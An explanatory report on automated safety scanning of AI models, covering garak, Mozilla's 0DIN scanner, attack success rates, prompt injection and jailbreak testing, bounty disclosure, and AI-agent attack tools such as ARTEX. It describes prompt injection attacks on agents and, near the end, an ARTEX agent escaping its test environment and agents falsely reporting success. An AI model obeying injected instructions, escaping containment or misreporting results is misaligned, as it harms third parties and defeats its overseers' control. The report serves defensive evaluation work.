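# Open-source and commercial safety scanning of deployed AI models

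## How a safety scan of an AI model works

A safety scan automatically tests an AI model with hostile inputs to measure how often the model does something it should not. Most scanned models are large language models (LLMs), which take in text and return text. Deployers have the most practical need for these tests. They are the organisations that put a model into use in their own product or service, whether or not they built it. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) starts with a typical case in which a team has launched an internal chatbot on an openly downloadable model. The chatbot works well, and the security staff then ask whether anyone has tested it for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its rules forbid.

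A safety scanner is software that sends a model many adversarial inputs, judges the replies automatically and reports how often the model failed. It automates work that testers can also do by hand, such as looking for jailbreaks. Attacking a system as an adversary would, by hand or with tools, is called red teaming, and security teams did it to ordinary software long before they did it to language models. Some scanners are free and have public code, while others are paid products whose workings are mostly private. Anyone who relies on the reported failure rate needs to know how the scanner produced it and how much of that process an outsider can inspect.

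Security vendors also use "scanning" to mean checking the file that holds a model. *AI Model Scanning vs. AI Red Teaming* (Peterson, 2025), written for TrojAI, a company in this market, distinguishes this check from a test of the model's behaviour. A model file can contain hidden code that runs when somebody loads the file, much like an infected e-mail attachment. A file scan checks for such code and labels the file safe or unsafe, but it detects only threats that the scanner's makers already know about. A file with no hidden code can still hold a model that gives dangerous answers, which only a test of behaviour will reveal. Below, "scan" means a test of behaviour.

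### From prompt to score

A scanner contains tests called probes. Each probe is a set of adversarial inputs with a shared aim, such as getting a chatbot to disclose personal data. The scanner sends an input to the target model, records the reply and passes both to an evaluator, which returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. In garak, a free scanner that Nvidia develops, the user names a target and a list of probes, and each probe comes with its own evaluators, called "detectors". *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compares four open scanners and finds that all of them pair an attacker with an evaluator.

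The usual summary is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that the evaluator counts as successful. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write it as

ASR(E) = (1/N) Σ E(xᵢ, M(xᵢ)), with the sum running from i = 1 to N.

Here N is the number of attempts and xᵢ is the i-th attack prompt. M is the target model, so M(xᵢ) is its reply to that prompt. E is the evaluator, which takes the prompt and the reply and returns a label of 0 or 1. Adding up the labels and dividing by N gives their average.

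Suppose a deployer runs one probe of 100 prompts, each of which tries to make a customer-service chatbot reveal another customer's address. The evaluator labels 12 replies 1 and the other 88 replies 0, so the ASR is 12/100, or 12%. The deployer then switches to a stricter evaluator that also counts a partial address as a leak, and it labels five more replies 1. The ASR rises to 17%, even though the replies are the same. Erez and colleagues put E on the left-hand side of the formula because the rate depends on both the model and the evaluator. The sample output in garak's *Reading the results* guide includes a real example, in which the same 20 replies were checked against two word lists for different kinds of abusive language. One list flagged no replies and the other flagged three, for failure rates of 0% and 15%.

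Evaluators are either rule-based or model-based. A rule-based evaluator applies fixed rules, usually by searching for particular words or patterns. If the tester has planted a secret code in the system, a search for that code takes little computing time and shows conclusively whether the reply contains it. Rules are less reliable when the result depends on meaning, and may misclassify a refusal in unexpected wording as compliance. A model-based evaluator gives the prompt and reply to another language model, with written instructions on what counts as a success. It can take meaning into account, but each judgement takes more computing time, and the verdict depends on the judging model and the wording of its instructions.

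Chance also affects a scan's results. If 12 of 100 independent attempts succeed, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 20%, so a result of 16% on a second scan would not be evidence of a change. By default, garak prints these intervals for samples of 30 or more, but it calculates them as if the detector made no mistakes unless it has figures on the detector's accuracy.

A plain average can also understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. The same prompt can produce a different reply each time, and an attacker needs only one that works. In an example from garak's *Reporting* page, a jailbreak succeeds on one reply in five, so the pooled ASR is only 20% even though the jailbreak works. For this reason, garak also computes the share of prompts that got through at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at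 least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so an attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries.

Staff at NIST, the US standards agency, tested prompt injection attacks on an AI agent, a model that can operate tools such as e-mail. In these attacks, instructions hidden in material that the model reads lead it to act against its user's wishes. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and 80% after 25 attempts (NIST *Technical Blog*, January 2025).

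### Static and adaptive tests

A static test sends the same fixed set of inputs to every target, while an adaptive test changes its inputs in response to the target's replies. PyRIT, a Microsoft tool that Brokman and colleagues examined, can run adaptive tests. One language model holds a conversation with the target, and after every reply an evaluator determines whether the attack has succeeded and whether to continue. A language model can also write varied attacks without receiving the target's replies, but such a test is not adaptive.

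Attacks developed for a specific model can succeed far more often than existing ones. NIST tested an agent running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, which had resisted known attacks comparatively well. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. NIST then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks against this model, using some of the tasks in a simulated office, and tried them on other tasks that had been held back. The success rate rose to 81%, and the attacks also worked in three other simulated settings. The model has long been superseded, so the 81% is not a current figure. But a static test could not have found the weakness, because the attacks that exposed it had not yet been developed.

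Static tests have their own advantage because every system gets the same questions. In an adaptive test, each system gets different prompts, and the result depends partly on how good the attacker was and how long it kept trying.

### The model and the system around it

M in the formula can stand for the model alone or for the model together with what the deployer adds to it. Deployers rarely give users a bare model. They add a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message. They may also connect tools and a store of documents, and filter inputs and outputs. In Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment*, part of the manual for the software company's AI platform, the user has to choose whether to test a bare model or a model combined with its protective filters.

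Including the system prompt in a scan can change the result substantially. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Cisco cybersecurity model passed 54.25% of tests on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, without a system prompt and 93.00% with one. A deployer who read only the lower figure would greatly underestimate the safety of a system that uses the prompt. But *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025), a benchmark for models connected to outside tools, tested 13 models and found no consistent benefit from safety prompts across models or types of attack. The results probably differ because the tests cover different dangers. A system prompt may lead a model to refuse a plainly harmful request but do little against hostile material that arrives through a tool.

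Many deployers use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system looks up relevant texts and adds them to the prompt. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) found that this can make a safe model less safe even when the documents are harmless. For Llama-3-8B, 81.8% of the unsafe answers came from sets of documents that a classifier had rated safe.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) then separated the possible causes by putting harmful questions to five open models under four conditions: with no documents, with Wikipedia articles of which one contained the answer, with articles on the same subject that lacked the answer, and with random harmless articles. Without documents, the models correctly answered between 6.4% and 26.0% of the harmful questions. When one of the articles contained the answer, they correctly answered between 41.0% and 90.7%. With articles on the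 subject that lacked the answer, three models gave unsafe replies at about their usual rate or below it, while two gave more. Qwen-2.5-7B ranked third of the five for safety without documents and last when an article contained the answer. Adding a document store can therefore change how models rank on safety, so a deployer has to test the combination of model and documents it runs.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security standards, recommends in its *AI security testing* guide that testers send attacks through the same interface as production traffic, with the production prompts, tools, permissions and filters in place. It also recommends repeating the run because replies vary.

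What counts as a failure also depends on the deployer's context. OWASP gives the example of a car dealer's chatbot that quotes prices. Quoting a price is harmless almost anywhere else, but at a car dealer it could be binding. The developers of garak have begun to make their scanner account for context, but its *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* guide describes the feature as experimental and incomplete as of July 2026.

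### What can be open and what can be closed

Open-source software comes with published code that anyone may run, study and alter. Commercial scanners are products that a company sells, usually without publishing how they work. Some companies, such as Promptfoo, use a business model called open core, in which the basic software is open source and the company sells additional features, content or services. These labels describe the software and its licence. They don't show whether most of what someone would need to check a given result is public, because a scan has five parts and its owner can publish or withhold each one separately.

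| Part of the scan | What it consists of | What an outsider cannot do if it is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The software that sends prompts and collects replies | Run the same scan on another system, or look for bugs |
| Prompts | The adversarial inputs | See what the scan covers, and whether the inputs are really harmful |
| Evaluator | The rules, or the judging model and its instructions | Find out what counted as a success |
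| Raw transcripts | Every prompt and reply, with its label | Label the replies again and recompute the ASR |
| Results | The scores, for each probe or overall | Learn how the system did |

A result is reproducible if an outsider can obtain it again from the published inputs, settings and scoring rules. Open code alone is not enough. The log of a garak run contains the model's settings and all prompts, replies and scores, and garak's *FAQ* recommends the log to auditors. But only whoever ran the scan has the log by default, and a deployer may publish only the headline percentage. Some test owners publish scores and methods but keep the prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models on them.

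Readers can check whether a high jailbreak success rate is evidence that a model is unsafe only if they can see the prompts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reread the public part of a large jailbreak study that had reported success rates above 80% for prompts on political activities. Of the ten prompts in that category, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two no violation.

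### Three uses of a scan

People use scans to find a fault, compare two systems, or show that a system is safe. Finding a fault requires the least evidence, and showing that a system is safe requires the most.

One transcript is enough to find a fault. If the customer-service chatbot has given away an address, the deployer can read the exchange, confirm the leak and start fixing it. The prompts don't need to be representative, and a false alarm takes only a few minutes of reading to rule out. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism.

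Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each must measure its quantity accurately. They find published work that violates the first condition. One paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival, but it counted the new method as successful if any of 392 sampled replies to a prompt succeeded, while the rival had only one reply per prompt. A prompt that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

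The second condition can fail even when the prompts and the number of tries match. In an example the researchers constructed, two systems each give way to exactly half of all attacks, and the evaluator correctly judges 80% of each system's replies. Because its mistakes lean in opposite directions for the two systems, one scores 60% and the other 46%. In their FAQ, garak's developers answer "No" to the question of whether the results have scientific validity, and add that scores from different probes cannot be meaningfully compared.

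Showing that a system is safe is harder still, because the claim also covers attacks that nobody has tried. If all 100 prompts in the example had failed, and the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3%. That bound assumes that the evaluator misses no successful attacks, and it applies only to prompts of the same kind, while attackers can use others. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports results for three defences, PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, that looked strong on static tests. Attacks that could adapt to the defence succeeded up to 50.0% of the time.

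More prompts of the same kind would not have closed that gap. NIST recommends competitions in which human red-teamers attack real models and defences, because human red-teamers tailor their methods as real adversaries do. OWASP asks testers to list every category of threat they left untested and to treat each omission as a finding, so readers at least know which threats a clean result does not cover.

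## Mozilla's 0DIN scanner and the case for free testing

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, has a security team called 0DIN that pays outside researchers for ways to make AI models misbehave. On 23 March 2026, 0DIN released a safety scanner as open-source software, and Mozilla promoted it more widely in April. The scanner uses garak to run the tests, and 0DIN added a graphical interface, scheduled scans, comparisons between models and PDF reports. It can also test a chatbot through its ordinary web page, so a deployer doesn't need a programming interface to the model. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and alter the code, including in commercial products.

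Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* lists 179 community probes in 35 families of weakness, plus six probes from 0DIN's bug bounty programme. According to 0DIN's documentation, the 179 come from garak's library, so anyone could already run them for free. Only the six bounty probes were new test material, and the rest of the release made existing tests easier to run. Mozilla says it opened the scanner because keeping it closed would make 0DIN "marginally stronger while leaving the broader internet weaker".

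### How a paid submission becomes a probe

A bug bounty is a payment to an outsider who reports a fault. Under 0DIN's terms, last updated on 2 October 2026, a researcher first sends a short summary that names the affected models. 0DIN replies within three working days, saying whether the weakness is in scope and roughly what it might pay. The researcher can then send the full details, which 0DIN tries to confirm within two weeks. The weakness must be original, unknown to the public and present in the latest generation of a commonly used model.

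0DIN's *Program Scope* lists rewards of $500 to $1,000 for jailbreaks that get past a model's safety rules and up to $15,000 for extracting the model's learned parameters. Once 0DIN and the researcher have a contract, 0DIN sends the vendor an outline of the weakness, and the vendor can ask for the full report.

0DIN's triage team then sorts the submission into a catalogue of jailbreak types and, where it sees fit, writes a probe. Deployers can run the probe to test their own systems against the attack, which the submission has shown to work on certain models. The six published bounty probes use JEF as their evaluator, an open-source library from 0DIN that measures how much prohibited content a reply contains. Outsiders can therefore inspect their code, prompts and scoring rules. Some submissions never become probes, and 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty* says that a validated submission may instead become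 a finding for a customer or a signal for evaluating models.

Probes made this way are useful because each began as an attack that a person got to work on a real model. But they are also limited by what the bounty programme rewards. 0DIN pays for weaknesses in popular models and for applications in which a hostile prompt leads to an unauthorised action, so researchers look for those. It doesn't accept jailbreaks about illegal drugs for any of the nine Anthropic models on its list, for instance. A car dealer whose chatbot might quote a binding price will find nothing about that risk in a library of bounty findings.

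0DIN contrasts its regularly updated library with "a static checklist". New probes keep a test current, but a test with fixed prompts is still static.

### The argument for free testing

Mozilla's reason belongs to a longer argument that rigorous testing should be free to all deployers. It has five premises:

- Many deployers have no red team.
- Untested systems harm people other than the deployer.
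- Attackers already know many of the techniques that a scanner uses.
- Another copy of a piece of software costs almost nothing.
- Anyone can inspect and improve an open tool.

If all five hold, a price on testing shuts out deployers who need it and gives the public little protection in return.

The evidence for the first premise is thin. Mozilla writes that not every organisation has a red team or the time for adversarial testing, and 0DIN claims that most organisations running AI have never stress-tested their models. Neither cites a survey, and both are selling tests. Mozilla's weaker claim is easy to believe, since red teaming is specialist work and a small firm with one chatbot is unlikely to employ anybody for it. But a firm without a red team may also have nobody to install a scanner, choose the probes and read the transcripts. SourcePulse's *ai-scanner by 0din-ai*, a profile in a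 directory of open-source projects, notes that the quick installation relies on Docker, a tool for running packaged software, and that the user has to set a secret key and a database password. Even when the software is free, a deployer can be unable to use it for lack of skill or of permission to attack the system.

The moral case for free testing rests on harm to outsiders. When a chatbot reveals a customer's address, the customer suffers most of the harm. A deployer that compares the price of a scan only with its own likely losses will therefore test too little. Suppose a scan costs $2,500 for the licence and $500 in staff time, and would prevent an expected loss of $1,000 to the deployer and $9,000 to its customers. The total benefit far exceeds the $3,000 cost, but the deployer would lose money on the scan. A free licence would cut the deployer's cost to $500 and give it a reason to run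 the scan. If the staff time cost $1,500, a free licence would not be enough. Harm to outsiders therefore supports a legal duty to test, or liability for harm, at least as well as it supports free software. A scan also protects customers only if somebody fixes the problems it finds.

Mozilla's release told attackers nothing new about the 179 community probes, which were already public. The six bounty probes may have been new to attackers, but Mozilla says that these had worked against production systems before 0DIN "closed the loop", which suggests that vendors had at least had a chance to respond. But a vendor's fix may not reach everyone. A deployer that downloaded an open model a year ago still has the old version, and a published attack may still work on it. That deployer is more exposed after publication, but also has the most to learn from running the probe.

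In April, the blogger ppb1701 argued in *The Rocket They Built Yesterday Morning* that Mozilla had handed a weapon to governments and criminals. Part of the case relies on the mistaken claim that new bounty findings reach every copy of the scanner within hours. Mozilla reserves most of them for paying customers. The post is right that users can connect the scanner to other sources of probes, as 0DIN's documentation confirms. It doesn't show that anyone has used the scanner in an attack, and the wider question of misuse applies to any published attack tool.

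Copying the code costs almost nothing, so charging for each copy excludes users without saving 0DIN any money. That is a good reason to give away finished software, but someone still has to pay to run scans and write new probes. Users supply the computer and the access to the model, and commercial model providers normally charge for each prompt and reply. If all of the nearly 500 unpublished probes that Mozilla advertises were jailbreaks, and each came from one submission at the listed rate of $500 to $1,000, the bounties would total about $250,000 to $500,000, not counting the wages of the people who check submissions.

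The last premise has already been tested in practice. 0DIN's *Vulnerability Scanner* advertises a "transparent, auditable codebase", and within three weeks of the release somebody had found a serious fault in the scanner. Security Point Break's *Critical AI Red-Team Scanner Flaw Revives an Old Security Lesson* (2026) explains that any logged-in user could run commands on the server and steal passwords and the keys to other services. Several organisations can share one installation, so one could have reached another's data. The fault was in the software 0DIN added, not in garak.

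Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-38966* (2026) credits a researcher, Aussinfosec, with discovering the fault. According to vuln.today's *0Din Scanner*, a repaired version was available from 13 April, almost four weeks before the public notice of 8 May. Security Point Break mentions reports that attackers had exploited the fault, but in the official record, MITRE's *Remote code execution via JavaScript injection in `BrowserAutomation::PlaywrightService`* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA notes only a proof of concept, a demonstration that an attack is possible. The record rates the fault's severity at 9.9 out of 10.

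The episode supports the premise in part. An outsider found the fault and 0DIN repaired it quickly, although it's unclear from the record whether reading the public code helped. Meanwhile, the security tool left early users' own secrets exposed. Openness lets people inspect a tool, but a deployer with no red team will depend on strangers to do so.

### What Mozilla kept back

The free edition has every feature of the software, and 0DIN's *Open-Source AI Security Scanner* promises no licence caps or paywalled functions. Only the paid, managed Enterprise edition includes Mozilla's nearly 500 pre-disclosure probes, which test for weaknesses that are not yet public. Mozilla advertises these probes as advance notice of new techniques.

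0DIN also described two intermediate tiers in March, for organisations that it invited to a free trial of the hosted service.

| Edition | Probes from the bounty programme | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|
| Free, run by the user | Six at launch | None from 0DIN; the user supplies the computer and access to the model |
| Small Business tier, by invitation | All published probes and the 150 oldest pre-disclosure weaknesses | 10 scans a week |
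| Business tier, by invitation | All published probes and the 300 oldest pre-disclosure weaknesses | 100 scans a week |
| Managed Enterprise edition | Nearly 500 pre-disclosure probes | Mozilla's announcement gives none |

Even the invited organisations got only the oldest unpublished material, which is normally the closest to publication. 0DIN also releases some material for free outside the scanner. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Feed*, the free plan of its subscription service includes summary data about each report and downloadable packs of probes, but only paying subscribers can see the sample prompts and models' replies. 0DIN's *Product Updates* reports that in May 2026 the team also put a collection of its public disclosures on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data.

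It is hard to establish how long free users wait for new probes. In March, 0DIN described a 120-day timeline under which each weakness stays confidential for the first 119 days. It also counted more than 719 documented weaknesses and more than 570 probes after what it called two years of work, or about one weakness a day. If probes stayed unpublished for at most 119 days, 0DIN would have had to add about four a day to have nearly 500 unpublished at once. Either submissions had risen steeply or many weaknesses stay private for much longer than 119 days.

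The October terms allow a longer wait because they set no deadline for publishing a weakness in a model. 0DIN publishes when it decides, "in our sole discretion", that the weakness no longer matters much for mainstream models. The 120-day limit now applies only to weaknesses in applications whose vendor has responded.

#### Why hold anything back?

The best defence of the delay is that vendors need time to repair a fault before every attacker can read about it. Such delays are ordinary practice in software security. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* states that Google rewards only researchers who give it time to fix a problem before disclosing it. A probe contains a working attack, so a free download would give that attack to deployers and criminals on the same day.

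Researchers also need to be paid, and model developers don't always pay them. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks, although the company runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms. A researcher with an ordinary jailbreak of an OpenAI model may therefore be unable to sell it to the company. 0DIN says openly that it pays researchers for their findings and turns those findings into products. Security companies did this before there were chatbots to test. Trend Micro's *About TrendAI™ Zero Day Initiative™ (ZDI)* describes buying exclusive information about unpatched software flaws from independent researchers.

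The vendors' need for time explains why the public has to wait, but not why a customer may have the attack at once. Detectify (2019), a company that scans websites for faults, chose not to scan for unrepaired flaws right away, even for its customers. It reasoned that a customer could do nothing useful with the result and that exposing the flaw would be unfair to the vendor. The first reason is weaker for AI models, because a deployer can add a filter, rewrite the system prompt or disconnect a tool without waiting for the model's developer. The second still applies, because the scanner has to send its prompts to the customer's system, where the customer can record them. Keeping the attack secret then depends on the good behaviour of every customer, and gets harder as sales grow.

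The case for secrecy also fits poorly with 0DIN's own sales material, which says attackers are often already trying the techniques in its newest probes. If so, withholding them protects free users less than it seems to, because the people most likely to misuse a technique already have it and deployers don't know to look for it. If attackers mostly don't have the techniques, the delay makes sense and the sales claim is exaggerated. This probably varies by weakness, and 0DIN publishes no figures on how many of its unpublished techniques attackers already use.

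#### What older tests are worth

Free users get the older tests, which are less useful than their age alone would suggest because, under the October terms, 0DIN publishes a model weakness only when the attack has largely stopped working on mainstream models. A deployer that uses an up-to-date mainstream model should therefore expect these probes to fail, and a low ASR on them is little evidence of resistance to current attacks. The probes are more informative for a deployer with an older or less common model. They can also reveal whether a change of model or system prompt has made an old attack work again.

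The handicap also falls on the wrong deployers. If testing should be free because untested systems harm outsiders, the newest tests should go where failure would do the most damage. Under 0DIN's arrangement, they go to whoever can pay. A small clinic and a large bank may both have chatbots that could expose private records, and the clinic's small budget doesn't reduce the risk to its patients.

0DIN could widen access without publishing everything at once. It hand-picked the participants in its March trial from applicants and gave them unpublished weaknesses. It could permanently give vetted clinics, schools or charities the same access, though it would lose some sales and more people would know each secret. The case for charging is even weaker after disclosure. Wordfence, which protects WordPress websites, said in a 2024 post that it pays bounties for flaws and then republishes the findings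 for free, with automated access. A company can therefore fund bounties without charging for old findings if it has something else to sell.

### Who pays for a free test

Critics of free tools can argue either that nobody will fund the tools properly or that their owners will fund them as advertising.

The scanner's code appears well maintained. The release-tracking page *0din-ai/ai-scanner* on releasealert.dev counted 29 releases, averaging about one every two and a half days. It is harder to tell whether Mozilla is keeping the probes current. Mozilla promised to add bounty findings to the free library over time, but about two months after the launch SourcePulse still listed the original 179 community probes in 35 families. This is weak evidence of neglect, because the count excludes the bounty probes and two months is a short time. The announcement does not commit Mozilla to a rate of new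 probes or to a budget, and free users have no contract to enforce.

Marketing is clearly part of the purpose. 0DIN calls the open scanner "the delivery mechanism" for the findings it collects from researchers, and the web page for the free edition ends with an invitation to ask about the paid one. 0DIN also announced an offer in the week of the release that looks very much like a free sample. It combined free scan consultations with 19 "bonus 0-days", a term for weaknesses that are not yet public or repaired.

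In its announcement, Mozilla offers organisations a free scan of their AI systems that reports the attack success rate (ASR), a breakdown by type of attack and a comparison with leading models. Mozilla presents the offer as help for organisations with no red team. On 0DIN's website, the same kind of offer is the first step in a sales process. The free assessment covers one chatbot, application or agent, and later steps offer wider coverage through the paid scanner, which 0DIN recommends for large security departments and regulated companies.

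0DIN hopes its free assessment will lead to sales, but that doesn't make the findings false. A deployer doesn't have to buy anything to confirm and fix a leak that the assessment exposes, and a small firm that would otherwise have done no testing is better off.

The motive matters more for the summary figures. A company that sells protection gains when a prospective customer sees an alarming failure rate, and 0DIN chooses the probes, the evaluator and the models for comparison. A deployer that runs the free edition can check a rate, but it can reproduce the assessment only if 0DIN used public probes. The comparison with leading models is also hard to interpret if 0DIN tested those models without the additions that a deployer makes.

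A reassuring result needs at least as much care. 0DIN's website invites customers to "prove your controls hold" and says a free assessment can provide packets of audit evidence. Testing one application with a limited set of attacks can't prove that its controls hold. An auditor who receives such a packet should ask which probes 0DIN ran and what it left out.

Funding that doesn't depend on sales, such as public grants or fees from model developers, would better address both worries. Mozilla's announcement proposes neither. Paying customers fund the bounties that eventually supply the free library, so 0DIN has a reason to maintain both the paid and free versions, but also to keep the free one some way behind.

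### Use and criticism since the release

Public signs of interest in the scanner are modest. In late May, SourcePulse counted 541 stars, the bookmarks that users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to projects they like. Only 34 had come in the previous 30 days. A later count by releasealert.dev was 544. SourcePulse also recorded no reports of problems and 18 proposed changes to the code in 30 days. That count doesn't separate 0DIN's staff from outsiders, so it is poor evidence that a community is improving the tool. In May, Security Point Break looked for figures on downloads or use by companies and found none.

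No deployer appears to have published an account of using the free scanner on a live system, and no outsider appears to have published a test of its results. 0DIN's website quotes Cisco, the network equipment company, praising the product's "depth of analysis", but 0DIN selected the quotation, and it doesn't mention the free edition. Outsiders have separately studied the accuracy of garak, which runs the scanner's tests.

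Apart from ppb1701's post and the report of the security fault, there has been little criticism of the scanner. The most useful question came from a visitor to its page on Product Hunt, a site for new products. On that page, *Mozilla 0DIN AI Scanner*, the visitor asked whether the scanner tests for hostile instructions that arrive through documents and connected tools, or only for those that a user types in. If it tests only typed instructions, a clean result would not cover the main danger for a chatbot that reads e-mail or searches stored documents. The page shows no reply from 0DIN.

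## HexStrike AI and the risk of publishing attack tools

ppb1701 was not the first to warn that a free AI security tool would arm criminals. In September 2025, the security company Check Point (2025) reported that criminals were discussing HexStrike AI, an open-source program that lets a language model operate more than 150 existing hacking tools. Its developer, Muhammad Osama, published it for penetration testing, in which testers attack a network with its owner's permission to find the weak points before a criminal does. HexStrike AI therefore differs from garak and 0DIN's scanner, which attack a model. It uses a model to attack computers. But the makers of both kinds of tool have to decide whether to publish working attacks.

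### What Check Point observed

Check Point's evidence came from posts on underground forums, where people discussed using HexStrike AI against three flaws that Citrix had just disclosed in NetScaler, its line of networking equipment. Some claimed that the tool cut the time needed to exploit such flaws from days to under ten minutes. They were anonymous and may have been boasting or had something to sell. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* called them "alleged threat actors" and noted that nobody had independently verified the tool. In the outlet's own trial, HexStrike AI gathered information on some websites, but this didn't show that it could break into them.

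The reported timing is also doubtful. Check Point wrote that the discussion began "within hours of its release", but Cybernews' *New era begins* dates HexStrike AI's release to July, weeks before Citrix disclosed the flaws in late August. The discussion probably began within hours of Citrix's disclosure instead. Cybernews also stated that attackers had exploited the flaws with HexStrike AI, but the Check Point passage it quotes mentions only discussion.

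The security firm Anvilogic noted that attackers exploited the most serious Citrix flaw. But SC Media describes that flaw as a zero-day, which attackers can use before a fix exists, so the attacks alone are not evidence that anyone used HexStrike AI. None of this coverage linked the tool to a named victim.

Check Point was right that criminals would adopt HexStrike AI, but in September 2025 it had shown only that they were interested. Better evidence came more than a year later, when Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) listed HexStrike AI among the open-source tools that Google's analysts found attackers running in 2026.

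### CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX in real intrusions

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a stronger case, in which a Russian-speaking criminal got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Team Cymru, a company that tracks malicious internet traffic, then linked the attacker to CyberStrikeAI, an open-source testing platform similar to HexStrike AI.

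SC Media's *Novel CyberStrikeAI tool exploited in attacks* reports that Team Cymru found CyberStrikeAI running on 21 internet addresses, one of which had communicated with breached firewalls. The attacker therefore very probably had the tool, but it's unclear how much it contributed to the attacks. The Hacker News (2026) went further than the published evidence in reporting that the attacker had used it to carry them out. Amazon attributed the break-ins to commercial AI services, weak passwords and management access left open to the internet. CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* adds that the attacker also used part of Metasploit, a much older open tool, and moved on when a network was well defended.

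The evidence is much firmer for ARTEX, which a developer using the name Autumn-27 published on 26 July 2026. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps with the help of an outside language model. *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), from the security company CrowdStrike, linked the tool on 7 October to a campaign in which attackers stole data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, CrowdStrike traced the attacks to one internet address, where it found a copy of ARTEX. From there it reached a second server that held the tool's settings and records of the attacker's AI sessions.

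The victims confirmed the losses. The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* reports Shinhan Bank's estimate that about 25,000 customers were affected. This case therefore has a known tool and the attacker's own records, as well as the victims' confirmation.

Other groups also used ARTEX, but their campaigns had far more targets than confirmed break-ins. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), issued on 13 November, first reported that one attack had "enabled access" to the accounts of more than 2,250 organisations, all customers of the backup services supplier ConnectWise. Six days later, Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) carried a version of the alert that mentioned only "attempted sign-ins". iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports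 that the security firm Huntress identified at least 162 actual compromises. The table also includes figures from Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) on VAPOR PANDA, an espionage group that CrowdStrike links to China.

| Campaign using ARTEX | Reported targets | Confirmed damage |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean banks | At least nine banks | Theft of data on about 67,000 people |
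| ConnectWise customers | More than 2,250 organisations | At least 162 compromised |
| VAPOR PANDA | More than 200 organisations | Intruders active inside nine |

Counts of installed copies are even less informative about harm. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) found 1,608 live copies that anyone could reach over the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* reports that Censys, a company that maps internet-connected machines, counted 1,465, but about 650 of those were in two blocks of identically configured hosting. Some copies may also belong to legitimate testers.

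#### What the tool added

Ten ARTEX operators had left their databases open, which let Check Point see what the agents had done. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) describes a cryptocurrency campaign with 292 objectives, in which the agents exchanged 400,791 messages and reported 230 findings without further operator instructions. The campaign earned nothing, partly because agents sometimes mistook a successful server reply for a successful theft. Check Point also found serious compromises across the ten databases, so the tool can do damage even though its reports of success are unreliable.

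It's harder to say how many of these attacks would have happened without ARTEX, because criminals had other AI help before its release. Business Standard's *Russian-speaking cybercriminals hacked 7 firms using SpaceX's Cursor AI* describes chat logs from April and May 2026 in which a ransomware gang used Cursor, a closed commercial coding assistant, during break-ins at several companies. The security firm that found the logs estimated that Cursor probably made the gang 30% to 50% faster, but Reuters couldn't determine how much it had contributed. Even with other AI available, keeping ARTEX private would have denied criminals a free system already built for intrusion.

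Defenders have used the published code too. In November, a researcher's ARTEX agent escaped its test environment and broke into an internal application at WorkOS, a company that makes tools for software developers. WorkOS then began running ARTEX against its own systems. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that ARTEX touched at least one decoy in each of 59 test runs, usually within five minutes. Tracebit sells such decoys and designed the test. It could run the test only because it had the same tool as the attackers.

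### How far these cases apply to model scanners

None of these cases involves a scanner for AI models, and a model probe is usually much less dangerous than a network attack tool. ARTEX can give its user passwords, customer records or control of a computer, while a jailbreak probe produces text that the model's rules forbid. The harm from that text depends on whether it is useful for a crime and hard to get elsewhere, and a successful jailbreak often embarrasses the deployer more than anyone else.

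The difference shrinks when the model is an agent that can act, for example through access to e-mail or customer accounts. An attack then harms third parties, as a network intrusion does, and the attacker gains data or money. Publishing a prompt injection probe for such agents is therefore riskier than publishing a probe that gets a chatbot to swear.

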